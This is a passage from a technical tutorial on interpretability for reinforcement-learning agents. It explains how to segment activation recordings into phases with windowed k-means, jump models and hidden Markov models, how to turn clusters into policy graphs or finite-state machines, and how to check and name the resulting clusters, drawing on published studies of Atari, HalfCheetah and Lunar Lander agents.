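The same frame can also belong to two different strategies. Zahavy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent walks to a ball and then returns to its starting point. The routes overlap, so clustering by position groups the two trips together. The researchers fixed this by hand, replacing the agent's horizontal position x with 2L − x once it had reached the ball, where L is the width of the maze. This moved the return trip into a mirror image of the maze, and the clusters then matched the two skills. With a real agent, the analyst has to hope that the activations already separate the two trips, or use the order of the frames to tell them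 apart.

### Clustering short windows

One remedy is to label each moment by looking at its neighbours in time as well. Zahavy and colleagues changed the assignment step of k-means so that moment t goes to the cluster j with the smallest value of:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖², for i from t − w to t + w

The other steps stay the same. *Visualizing Dynamics* used w = 2, a window of five frames, and 20 clusters. The extended study tried values of w from 1 to 7 and 15 to 25 clusters. Both ran the algorithm on three numbers per moment (the two t-SNE coordinates and the value estimate) rather than on the 512 activations. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better than the researchers' chosen Atari models, but this is a weak test because random clusters ignore both similarity and time.

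The sum above equals (2w + 1)‖x̄ − μⱼ‖² plus a constant, where x̄ is the average of the window. The method therefore smooths the recording and assigns each smoothed point to its nearest centre. This removes flicker but loses the order of the frames. An agent at positions 3, 4 and 5 on its way out has the same average as one at 5, 4 and 3 on its way back, so the method can't separate the two trips.

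Stacking the frames of a window into one long vector keeps their order, so the vectors (3, 4, 5) and (5, 4, 3) are distinct, with a squared distance of 8. But Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows* that k-means on stacked windows can fail badly in three ways.

When the windows are short compared with the recording, the cluster centres tend to be flat lines. The researchers took 42 years of Apple's share price, on a logarithmic scale, and sorted its 100-day windows into ten clusters. Each centre was nearly constant, so the clusters grouped the windows by price level rather than by how the price moved. An analyst who stacks frames to capture movement may get much the same clusters as single frames would give.

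When the windows cover a large part of the recording, the clusters are often blocks of time. For a random walk, the expected squared distance between two windows is proportional to the time between them. Alexeev and colleagues prove that the best clusters for these expected distances are blocks of equal length. Activations that drift slowly during an episode could likewise split into "early", "middle" and "late" clusters, which an analyst might mistake for three strategies.

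The third problem arises with repetitive movement. If the window is as long as one stride of a running robot, every window contains a whole stride, and the windows differ only in where the stride starts. Shifting all the cluster centres by a few frames then gives an equally good solution, so different runs of k-means can return different phases.

Hallac, Vare and colleagues (2017), in *Toeplitz Inverse Covariance-Based Clustering of Multivariate Time Series Data*, define each cluster by which measurements depend on which others, within a time step and from one step to the next, rather than by the distance between windows. They require these relationships to be the same wherever the window starts. In a car, for example, braking might relate to steering differently during a turn than while slowing down in a straight line. They recommend fairly small windows, because a long one often straddles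 two phases.

### Penalising changes of cluster

Hallac and colleagues also charge a fixed cost whenever two neighbouring moments fall into different clusters. This cost works with ordinary k-means too. Bemporad, Breschi and colleagues (2017), in *Fitting Jump Models*, give a general framework in which the simplest case is to minimise:

Σₜ ‖xₜ − μ(sₜ)‖² + λ × (number of changes of cluster)

Here sₜ is the cluster at step t, μ(sₜ) is its centre and λ is the penalty. The procedure is:

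1. Start with some cluster centres.
2. Find the sequence of labels with the lowest total cost. For each step t and cluster j, the lowest cost of any sequence ending in j is C(t, j) = ‖xₜ − μⱼ‖² + min(C(t − 1, j), λ + minᵢ C(t − 1, i)). The algorithm calculates these costs from the first step to the last, then traces the best sequence backwards.
3. Move each centre to the average of its vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

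In the example below, a single activation rises from near 0 to near 1, with a blip at step 3. Cluster A is centred at 0 and cluster B at 1.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Nearest centre | A | A | B | A | B | B | B |
| Average of three frames | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Penalty of 0.5 per change | A | A | A | A | B | B | B |

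The window removes the blip but puts the real change one step too early, because the average at step 4 already includes the high value at step 5. The penalty removes the blip and puts the real change at the correct step. Labelling step 3 as B would reduce the squared error by 0.2 but add two changes, so any penalty above 0.1 per change prevents it. A penalty above 2.0 also prevents the real change, and every step is then assigned to cluster B.

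With no penalty, the method is ordinary k-means, and with a large enough one, it puts the whole recording into a single cluster. In between, the penalty λ sets a minimum length for phases. If a short stretch fits another cluster better by d per step, it becomes a separate phase only if it lasts more than 2λ/d steps. With λ = 2 and d = 0.5, it must last more than eight steps, so an analyst who chose this penalty can't treat the absence of shorter phases as a finding about the agent.

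*Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) applies jump models to financial markets. It describes a continuous version of these models that gives each moment a probability of belonging to each cluster, as a Gaussian mixture does.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model treats the phases as hidden states that produce the activations. It resembles a Gaussian mixture, except that the state at one step affects which state is likely at the next. The joint probability of the states s and the activation vectors x is:

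p(s, x) = p(s₁) p(x₁ | s₁) × Πₜ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) p(xₜ | sₜ), for t from 2 to T

The term p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) is a transition probability, the chance of moving from one state to another or staying in the same one. The term p(xₜ | sₜ) is an emission probability, which describes what each state tends to produce. For activations, it is usually a normal distribution with a separate mean and covariance for each state. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), a tutorial on records of people taking tests, notes that an analyst interprets a state mainly through its emissions.

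The usual fitting procedure, the Baum-Welch algorithm, alternates between two steps, like the procedure for fitting a Gaussian mixture. However, it uses the whole recording to calculate the probability of each state at each moment, and it also re-estimates the transition probabilities. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of states. It works like step 2 of the penalty method, but with probabilities instead of costs.

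The transition probabilities determine how long phases last. Suppose a state has a self-transition probability of 0.95, meaning a 95% chance of continuing for another step. Let D be the average length of the phase. Every phase lasts at least one step, and if it continues, its expected remaining length is again D. So D = 1 + 0.95D, which gives D = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 steps.

Bemporad and colleagues show that hidden Markov models are a special case of their jump models, in which each transition adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the objective. With two states and a self-transition probability of 0.95, changing state adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 more than staying. If both states in the example above have an emission variance of 0.1, this difference is equivalent to a penalty of 0.59. This penalty is between 0.1 and 2.0, so the Viterbi algorithm would return the same labels as the last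 row of the table.

The model makes two assumptions that game recordings often violate. One is that the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the agent has been in it. If phases last 20 steps on average, this assumption makes one step the most common length, and more than half of all phases last 14 steps or fewer. Jumps and refuelling trips vary much less in length.

This may matter little for labelling. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) used such a model to infer animals' behaviour from their neural activity. Replacing the learned transition probabilities with random ones changed the inferred states only slightly, which suggests that the emissions largely determined the labels in that study. Transition probabilities would matter more in a noisy recording where the states overlap.

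The other assumption is that, within a state, each activation vector is independent of the one before, which is not true of consecutive frames. If the activations drift during a phase, the model may split that phase into several states that only reflect the drift.

### The phases of a running robot

*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* studies HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot that moves in two dimensions. The researchers clustered the 17 variables that the policy observes, such as the height and tilt of the body and the angles and speeds of the joints, rather than the activations of the policy network, which has two hidden layers of 256 units. They used the actions, which are the torques on six joints, only at a later stage.

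The researchers recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps and reduced the observations to two dimensions with UMAP. They then grouped the points with Ward's method, which starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair that increases the variance within clusters least. They did this for every number of clusters from 2 to 20, and chose the number that made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one. The measure was the conditional entropy:

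H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of steps in cluster i, and pᵢⱼ is the share of steps in cluster i that lead to cluster j. The minimum was at ten clusters.

The clustering itself ignores time, and the entropy affects only the choice of how many clusters to use. The researchers describe this use of entropy as a temporal constraint that encourages consecutive states to share a cluster, but low entropy doesn't require that. A cluster that always leads to one particular other cluster has an entropy of zero, as does one the robot never leaves.

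In the published transition counts, only 244 of the 5,000 steps, about 5%, led to another step in the same cluster. If the same labels came in random order, about 11% would. The average phase lasts 1.05 steps, so nearly every phase is a single frame of the robot's stride.

| Cluster | What the robot is doing | Usual next cluster | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the air with its legs spread | 1 (74%) | 0.76 |
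| 1 | Touching down with the front leg | 2 (98%) | 0.61 |
| 2 | Pulling in the rear leg | 3 (95%) | 0.70 |
| 3 | Still pulling in the rear leg | 4 (98%) | 0.65 |
| 4 | Leaning back | 5 (87%) | 0.72 |
| 5 | Rising into the air | 0 (51%) or 6 (45%) | 0.90 |
| 6 | In the air, leaning further back | 7 (79%) | 0.68 |
| 7 | Landing on the rear leg or both legs | 8 (almost 100%) | 0.68 |
| 8 | Rising again | 9 (92%) | 0.85 |
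| 9 | Still rising | 0 (76%) | 0.82 |

The robot therefore has a short cycle of six clusters and a long one of ten, which separate after cluster 5. The clusters follow a regular order and their postures make sense, so they describe well how the robot runs, although they include no information from inside the network.

To connect the phases to the policy, the researchers fitted an explainable boosting machine to each phase. This model predicts each joint torque as a sum of separate curves, one for each observed variable, so a person can see how much each variable contributes. In cluster 0, the torques depended mainly on the body's height, its vertical speed and the thigh angles. In cluster 1, control of the front foot became more important.

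The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in the torques that the model explains. It ranges from 61% to 90%. It is lowest when the front leg lands, which the researchers attribute to sudden impact forces that smooth curves can't follow. The fits are decent, but the researchers don't compare them with one model fitted to all phases together, so it is unclear how much the division into phases helps. They also don't test the fitted models by using them to control the robot. Small errors in torque can build up over a stride, so the robot might fall over even if the model has a good R².

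For the branch after cluster 5, the researchers fitted separate models to the steps that led to cluster 0 and those that led to cluster 6. Both models relied on the body's tilt and the angle of the front thigh, but the speed at which the body was tilting had a notably stronger influence on the torques in the steps that led to cluster 6. They conclude that the policy switches between the two cycles according to this speed.

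That conclusion goes too far. The models show what influences the torques within each branch, not what determines which branch the robot takes, and they give no threshold, such as a tilting speed above which the robot enters the long cycle. The researchers also observe that clusters 6 to 9 seem to occur when the robot fails to return from cluster 5 to cluster 0. On that reading, the long cycle is a recovery from an imperfect stride, not a second strategy. A classifier that predicts the branch from the observations in cluster 5, tested on new episodes, would at least show whether tilting speed predicts the outcome.

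### A recurrent network that oscillates

Recording activations instead of observations brings a different problem, because a recurrent network can generate its own rhythm. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared an ordinary recurrent network with one that follows Dale's principle from neuroscience. In the second, each unit's outgoing connections to the other recurrent units are either all positive or all negative. Both played Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land gently. Each agent had an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate values.

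The researchers fitted five-state hidden Markov models to the recurrent states. Separately, they wrote rules that assigned each step to one of six task phases: free fall, braking, alignment, preparing to touch down, landed and crashed. For example, a step counted as preparing to touch down if the lander was low, slow, nearly upright and not yet touching the ground. They then measured how much information the models' labels and the task phases shared.

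In both the actor and the critic, the labels lasted longer and shared substantially more information with the task phases for the network that follows Dale's principle than for the ordinary network. The ordinary network's recurrent state repeated about every four steps, in episodes of about 500 steps. The hidden Markov model tracked this oscillation, so its labels changed rapidly and contained very little information about the landing.

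Wang and colleagues interpret the oscillation as a limit cycle, which is a closed loop of states that a system settles into and repeats. States near the loop move towards it, so the system returns to the same rhythm after a small disturbance. A hidden Markov model can describe a four-step loop by giving each position its own state. The labels then describe the activations accurately, but calling them "braking" or "alignment" would be a mistake, however well the model fits. The ordinary critic gave the higher likelihood on the training data, which the researchers attributed to overfitting.

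The rhythm in the recordings may come from the network itself or from its observations. If an agent hovers by firing its engine in regular bursts, its observations will oscillate too, and the recurrent state could be following them. Running the network forward with the observation held fixed would settle this. If the oscillation continued, it would come from the recurrent connections.

The comparison with the task phases also has two weaknesses. First, the agents didn't play equally well. With the training settings used for the published examples, the ordinary agent averaged a score of about −6 and the other about 45. The ordinary agent tended to hover near the ground and rarely reached the landing phases, so its activations had fewer phases to match. Second, the rules for braking and free fall depend partly on whether the main engine is firing. The actor's recurrent state determines that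 action, so some of the match between its labels and the task phases is built in.

### Checking the phases

Phase lengths are the easiest thing to check, and a histogram is more informative than an average. If most phases last one or two steps, that suggests flicker, a fast oscillation or a cycle of single frames like the robot's stride. If many are just above the minimum length that the penalty allows, the penalty is probably too strong. The analyst should use every frame, because keeping only every fourth would make a four-step oscillation look like a constant state.

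An analyst can choose the number of phases in the same way as the number of clusters, by checking how well each number fits the data and how closely repeated runs agree. *Two dissociable axes of brain hierarchical dynamics track universal and population-specific effects* (2026) did this for brain recordings. The researchers tried three to seven states, with five random starts for each, and chose five states because the fit was good and the runs gave similar labels. They then took the best of 30 runs with five states. State numbers are arbitrary, so state 2 in one run may be state 4 in another, and the analyst has to match the states before comparing runs.

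Adding states to a model can improve its predictions without making the phases more meaningful. *A Bayesian Penalized Hidden Markov Model for Ant Interactions* (2018) modelled how often ants feed each other. Three states predicted the data better than two, but two of the three had nearly the same feeding rate, at 0.0035 and 0.0040, compared with 0.0866 for the third. The three-state model also switched states around individual feedings, while a two-state model with a penalty switched at a more plausible rate. An analyst should therefore check what each extra state adds and merge states that are effectively the same.

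The last check compares the phases with logged game events, as *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* did with predators and eating. Some matches will occur by chance. Suppose an episode of 500 steps has 25 phase boundaries, and the analyst counts an event as matched if it falls within three steps of one. Each boundary then covers seven steps, and together they cover up to 175 steps, or 35% of the episode. About a third of all events would match even if the phases were unrelated to them. The analyst can get a fairer baseline by repeatedly shifting the whole sequence of labels by a random number of steps, because this keeps the lengths and order of the phases.

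It also matters whether a phase begins before or after the behavior it matches. If a phase in the Seaquest agent's activations always began just after the submarine started to rise, the activations might only reflect the movement on the screen. If the phase regularly began ten steps before the rise, the rise could not have caused it, but the falling oxygen level could have. To test for this, the analyst would need to compare moments with the same oxygen level in which the submarine did and did not go on to surface.

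## Turning clusters into a graph or a finite-state machine

Dividing an episode into phases produces a sequence of clusters, such as A, B, C, B, D. An analyst can combine many of these sequences into a graph by counting how often each cluster follows another. Each cluster becomes a node, and each observed move between clusters becomes an arrow. An arrow's weight is the percentage of exits from its starting node that lead to its end node. If a Breakout agent leaves "digging a tunnel" 40 times and goes to "ball above the wall" 30 of those times, that arrow has a weight of 75%.

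A graph shows what the agent tends to do next, and sometimes why. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, drew one for an agent playing Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The agent starts in a cluster where no pipe is nearby, then moves to one where it flaps as it reaches the first pipe. It then follows one of two routes, depending on whether the gap in the second pipe is higher or lower. Once the first pipe has left the screen, the cycle starts again. The arrows show the order of the clusters, but readers have to look at typical game states in each cluster to see why the route splits.

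Each arrow in the Flappy Bird graph represents a single step, so 98% of steps from the starting cluster lead back to it, which implies an average stay of 1/0.02 = 50 steps. Other analysts count only exits and record the length of each stay separately, which gives a semi-Markov model.

### How an arrow can mislead

A weighted arrow averages over everything the agent did before it reached the node. Suppose a recording contains 20 exits from cluster B:

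| Arrived from | Exits from B | Exits to C | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Either | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The graph has a single arrow from B to C with a weight of 45%, which describes neither case. A reader should expect the agent to go to C if it arrived from A, but not if it arrived from D. The weight also depends on how often the agent arrives from each. If 90 of 100 arrivals had come from A, the same behaviour would have produced a weight of 73%.

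The arrow would be reliable if the graph had the Markov property, which means that the next cluster depends only on the current one:

p(cₙ₊₁ | cₙ, cₙ₋₁, …) = p(cₙ₊₁ | cₙ)

Hidden Markov models assume the same about their states. An analyst can test the assumption by making a table like the one above for every node. By Fisher's exact test, a split at least as uneven as the one in that table would occur in only about one in 180 recordings if the previous cluster made no difference.

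One remedy is to split B into "B after A" and "B after D", whose arrows to C have weights of 80% and 10%. Another is to make every node stand for the current cluster and the one before it. With 20 clusters, this gives up to 20 × 19 = 380 nodes, and including the two previous clusters gives up to 7,220. Each node then has far fewer observations, so it is usually better to split only the nodes that fail the test.

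The test can fail even if the agent doesn't remember where it came from. If the network has no memory and sees the complete game state, the agent's earlier route can matter only through the present situation, so cluster B must combine situations that differ in some way, for instance in whether the ball is moving up or down. Running k-means again on the activations inside B may separate them, and the analyst can then look for what distinguishes the two groups. With a recurrent network, the difference could also be in the recurrent state.

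### The semi-aggregated decision process

In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor built graphs of this kind for DQNs playing Atari games. They clustered the t-SNE coordinates of the activations together with the value estimates, and drew each cluster as a node at its average position on the t-SNE map. They call the result a semi-aggregated Markov decision process because each node stands for many game states and a move between nodes can take many steps.

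*Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* treats each arrow as an option that starts in one cluster and stops on reaching another. This defines where the option starts and when it stops, but not its sub-policy, and the paper acknowledges that the model gives little information about what the agent does in between. In Breakout, one node had a single main exit and an average screen that showed the agent carving the left tunnel. Two others had several exits and average screens that were hard to interpret.

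The Atari emulator is deterministic, and in the follow-up study the agent moved at random only 5% of the time. A node with several exits must therefore come from either random moves or a cluster that combines different situations, as B does. The follow-up accepts that one cluster may contain several real states with different exits, and does not claim that its graphs are Markovian. It also drops arrows with a weight below 10%, which is partly why the graphs look tidy.

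The researchers checked a graph by calculating each node's value from the equation V = r + γᵏPV, where r is the reward collected on the way to the next node, k is the number of steps this takes, and P is the matrix of arrow weights. If a node collects a reward of 1 and leads in five steps to a node worth 2, then with γ = 0.99 its value is 1 + 0.99⁵ × 2 = 2.90. (Both papers print the solution of this equation with a plus sign where it needs a minus.) The calculated values correlated highly with the network's average value estimates for the same clusters. The graph therefore captures expected reward, but the correlation doesn't show that it predicts the agent's actions.

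The follow-up study also used the graph to identify runs that were going badly. The researchers estimated one set of arrow weights from high-scoring runs and another from low-scoring runs, then stopped any new run that fitted the low-scoring weights better. The runs they let finish averaged 400 points in Breakout, compared with 293 for all runs, and 6,780 compared with 5,641 in Seaquest. In Pacman the average rose only from 230 to 241. These averages rose because the bad runs were left out, not because the agent played better, although the paper presents them as improved performance. They are evidence that the order in which the agent visits clusters helps predict its final score.

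### Abstract policy graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced abstract policy graphs, which group game states rather than activations. Each state consists of yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has a certain item. The algorithm starts with one group for each action the agent takes. It then repeatedly splits a group by the feature with the greatest importance:

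I = (q₀ − q₁)√(p₀p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average value estimates for the group's states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group that those states make up. Splitting stops once no feature's importance exceeds a chosen threshold in absolute value.

Suppose having a key raises the average value from −6 to −2. If half the states in the group include the key, the importance has a size of 4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 2, which is above Topin and Veloso's threshold of 1, so the group splits. If only 1% of the states include the key, the importance is 4 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.4, and the group stays whole. The method can therefore leave a rare situation inside a larger node, even if it matters just as much when it occurs.

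The splits give each node an exact description. In one graph, for example, a node contains every state in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and the agent makes item 1 in all of them. All the states in a node share an action, so predicting the current action from the node is trivial. Topin and Veloso instead used the graph to predict actions several steps ahead, which requires the Markov assumption.

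They tested this on an artificial production task with 15 items, and therefore 32,768 possible states. When the task was deterministic, the predictions were consistently correct. When it was random whether making one item used up others, accuracy declined gradually as the number of steps increased. The graphs also stayed small. In tasks with up to about a billion states, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items.

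These policies came from value iteration, a classical algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of every state, so they may be much more regular than the policies a deep neural network learns.

Small graphs can still be hard to read. In *CAPS*, McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) added plain-language descriptions to the nodes of a similar graph. Users interpreted the agents' policies accurately 80% of the time with CAPS, compared with 10% with the next best method.

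### Clustering with attention maps

Bekkemoen and Langseth group game states by which inputs the policy relies on. A small network assigns each state to a cluster, and each cluster has an attention map, which gives every input a number g between 0 and 1. The method uses these numbers to create a masked version of the state:

ŝ = g × s + (1 − g) × s₀

Here s is the original state and s₀ is the state at the start of the game. An input with g = 1 keeps its value, and one with g = 0 returns to its starting value. Training searches for clusters and maps that barely change the policy's action probabilities while keeping most values of g low. In one Mountain Car cluster, for example, the agent accelerates left based on the car's velocity, regardless of its position.

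To measure fidelity, Bekkemoen and Langseth gave each cluster the action the policy favoured there on average, and played the game with these actions instead of the policy's own. They did the same with k-means clusters of the game states and of the activations in the policy's second-to-last layer. The table gives the average scores (higher is better).

| Environment | Clusters | Original policy | Attention maps | Activations | Game states |
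|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 5 | −114 | −133 | −114 | −200 |
| Cart Pole | 5 | 500 | 500 | 201 | 44 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −73 | −96 | −89 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 480 | 458 | 2 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 306 | 338 | 310 | 51 |

In four of the five environments, clusters of activations preserved much more of the agent's performance than clusters of game states. This supports the idea that a hidden layer groups situations by how the agent treats them, although the layer used here is only one step from the action. In Flappy Bird, the agent rarely flaps, so "do nothing" may have been the favoured action in every cluster. All six alternatives to the attention maps scored exactly 2.10, which fits this explanation.

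The attention maps did best in three environments, but Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of clusters by manually inspecting results, which may have favoured their own method. In Swimmer, their clusters also scored higher than the original policy. The score is therefore an imperfect measure of fidelity, because a replacement that outperforms the policy is not reproducing it.

### Extracting a finite-state machine

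A graph with weighted arrows can't play the game, because it doesn't specify what makes the agent follow one arrow rather than another. A finite-state machine does specify this. In a Moore machine, one type of finite-state machine, each state has an action, and each arrow has a symbol that stands for a kind of observation. The machine performs the action of its current state, receives an observation and follows the arrow with the matching symbol.

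Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such machines from recurrent agents:

1. Record the agent's recurrent states and the features its network computes from each screen. For Atari games, the researchers had the agent act partly at random (ε = 0.3) from some point in each episode.
2. Train one autoencoder on the recurrent states and another on the screen features. Each compresses its input into a code whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then rebuilds the input from the code.
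3. Insert both autoencoders into the network, so that everything the agent sees or remembers passes through the codes. If the score drops, train the combined network to match the original action probabilities.
4. Let this network play, and list the codes that occur. Each recurrent code becomes a state of the machine and each screen code becomes a symbol. The observed transitions fill in a table of which state follows which.
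5. Minimise the machine by merging states that the table gives no reason to keep apart, and symbols that have the same effect.

A recurrent code with 64 units has 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) possible values, but at most a few thousand occurred in any game. The method recovered exactly the smallest possible machine in 11 of 12 tests on artificial memory tasks for which that machine was known. The ranges below cover four combinations of code lengths for each Atari game.

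| Game | Network's score | States before minimising | States after | Symbols after | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,040–1,430 |

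The machines for the first four games play as well as the networks, or nearly as well. The Breakout machine loses about half the score because it never presses the fire button after clearing the first wall, which the player must do to continue. This situation is rare, and the autoencoders were trained on too few examples to reconstruct it well.

The structure of a machine can also show how it uses memory. In the three-state Pong machine, each symbol leads to the same next state regardless of the current state, so the machine needs no memory. The Bowling machine has only one symbol, so it plays a fixed sequence of moves whatever is on the screen. Koul and colleagues point out that this isn't obvious from watching the agent.

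### A second look at the machines

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found it very difficult to interpret the states of minimised machines. For example, one decision in a Ms. Pac-Man machine covered an early moment with rewards everywhere, another with a ghost very close, and a third near the end with few rewards left.

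Minimisation preserves a machine's actions but not the meaning of its states. Most of the transition table is empty, and the algorithm can fill the missing entries with any transition. Suppose states 17 and 80 both move up, but the recording contains state 17 only with symbol a and state 80 only with symbol b. The algorithm can merge them because none of their recorded entries conflict. When a game unfolds in almost the same way each time, most states occur with only one symbol, so unrelated moments are easily merged.

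Danesh and colleagues start with the full machine and simplify the drawing without merging states. For instance, where a run of states has only one way forward, they draw a single arrow labeled with the run's length. The nodes that remain are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. A Bowling machine with 630 states had only five decision points.

The simplified Pong machine had one decision point, which the agent reached once per round. The branches only reflected the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds. The researchers compared the screens that led to different branches and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the difference in their codes. The important pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, so an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent chooses its shot by watching the ball.

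To test whether such decisions mattered, the researchers removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score didn't fall, they left the branch out. In all seven Atari games they tried, this removed every decision point without lowering the score, including all 102 in one Space Invaders machine. Each machine became a fixed sequence of actions that didn't depend on what was on the screen. Agents trained with a second algorithm, R2D2, gave the same result.

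The outcome was different in control tasks with randomness. A machine for CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, kept two decision points and a perfect score. It switched from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity crossed a clear threshold. In Lunar Lander, one machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points and another kept 230 of 249.

The Atari games were deterministic versions, so a sequence of moves that works once will always work. The pruning therefore shows only that the machines didn't need to branch on the screen to keep their score under these conditions. It doesn't show that the networks ignore the screen, and most of the machines did branch on it before pruning. If the ball started somewhere new, the original network might still play well while the fixed sequence failed. Even so, a node that an observer calls "aiming past the opponent" may be just one step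 in a memorised routine.

When Danesh and colleagues tried their method on Atari games with randomness, different episodes produced mostly separate sets of states, and the machines were hard to analyse. The method may be inadequate for such games. They also suggest that the agents may store many fixed patterns and follow whichever is closest to the current situation.

### Few nodes or high fidelity

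Smaller machines can be less faithful to the agent. In Lunar Lander, minimising one machine from 1,426 states to 41 lowered its score from 180 to 165, and minimising another from 1,389 states to 19 lowered it from 205 to 147. Some of the drop may be due to chance, but the gaps in the transition table are a likely cause. A new episode can include combinations of state and symbol that never occurred in the recording, and the algorithm filled in those entries without evidence of what the agent would do.

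By contrast, *ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, reports that policy graphs with larger clusters had higher fidelity. Its method uses abstraction during training so that each cluster can cover more states, then clusters the abstract states so that all those in a cluster lead to the same action. Fidelity was up to 26.63% higher than with the best previous method, and users' predictions were 35.7% more accurate on average. The agents still earned competitive rewards. As with the Procgen agent's built-in clusters, though, the result may not carry over to ordinary agents.

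Counting nodes also leaves out much of the complexity. The Pong machine has only three states and about ten symbols, but it needs a neural network to turn each screen into a symbol. Since the machine doesn't need memory, nearly all of the agent's skill at Pong must be in that network, which the graph doesn't explain. In the extreme case, a graph with one node per action would explain nothing, yet it would have perfect fidelity if the original policy chose the node. A better test would be to give people only the game state and the written descriptions of the nodes, and ask them to predict the action.

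Strategies extend over time, so predicting several moves in a row matters more than predicting one. If a graph predicts the next node correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts an entire ten-move route correctly only about 60% of the time. An analyst could measure whole-route accuracy on held-out episodes for graphs with 5, 10, 20 and 40 nodes, and choose the smallest graph that is accurate enough. Rare situations need a separate check, because a failure like the Breakout machine's missing button press would barely change an average over all moves.

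## Giving the clusters names

A clustering algorithm labels moments with numbers, so a person has to decide that cluster 7 means "digging a tunnel". The name usually adds an interpretation. "The submarine rises when its oxygen is low" describes what happens, while "refuelling" also gives the movement a purpose, and another purpose might fit the same moments equally well.

Analysts name clusters by watching clips, asking a language model, comparing clusters with game variables, training probes or searching for logical formulas. Several of these methods don't use the agent's activations, so a name can accurately describe how the agent plays without corresponding to any cluster inside its network.

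### Watching clips

The most direct method is to watch short clips from a cluster and write down what they have in common. Clips from the centre of a cluster look more alike than the rest, so the analyst should pick clips at random from the whole cluster, each from a different episode. A small sample can still mislead, because a name that fits only 74% of a cluster will fit all ten of ten random clips about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

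The analyst should also watch clips from neighbouring clusters. "Moving left" may describe every clip in a cluster, but it is a poor name if it describes half the recording as well.

A language model can also name clusters from screenshots or a log of game variables, and it is fast enough to name thousands of them. But it has probably learned a lot about popular games from its training text. If the prompt mentions Breakout, the model can suggest "digging a tunnel" without any clips, as can a person who knows the game.

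A simple control is to include fake clusters made of random moments from the recording. If the model or person naming the clusters gives these equally confident names, a confident name is not evidence that a cluster has a theme.

### Comparing clusters with game variables

Zahavy and colleagues coloured their Atari maps by game variables and looked for areas of one colour. This can also be done numerically by comparing how often a variable holds inside a cluster with how often it holds in the whole recording. If a diver is on board in 60% of a cluster's moments, that is a strong clue when the overall figure is 10%, but almost useless when it is 58%.

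With 20 clusters and 200 variables, the analyst makes 4,000 comparisons. About 200 of them would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, and more if the analyst treats consecutive frames as independent. Any striking match is therefore worth checking on other episodes.

### Probes

A probe works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with a fact about the game, such as "the ball is to the right of the paddle", and tests whether a simple classifier can predict it from the activations. Most probes use logistic regression:

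p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation vector, p is the predicted probability that the fact is true, and w and b are the weights and constant, fitted using moments for which the answer is known.

In the toy paddle network, a probe can ignore h₁ and use 10 − 10h₂ as its score. For the ball to the right, the ball slightly further right, the ball to the left and the high ball to the right, the scores are 8, 9, −4 and 3. The first two scores give probabilities above 99.9% that the ball is on the right, and the others give 2% and 95%, so the probe is correct all four times. Yet the network prefers to go left for the high ball, even though its activations contain the fact that the ball is on the right.

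Probes are kept simple because a large network could learn to compute the fact itself, and its success would then be little evidence about what the agent represents. Training the same probe on the raw observations or on an untrained network also helps, because some facts are easy to decode from almost any input. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues compared their probes with probes trained on the raw observations.

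### Probing a Capture the Flag agent

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study to combine probes, maps and named behaviours. It appeared in *Science* in 2019, and DeepMind, where the researchers worked, described it for general readers that year in *Capture the Flag*.

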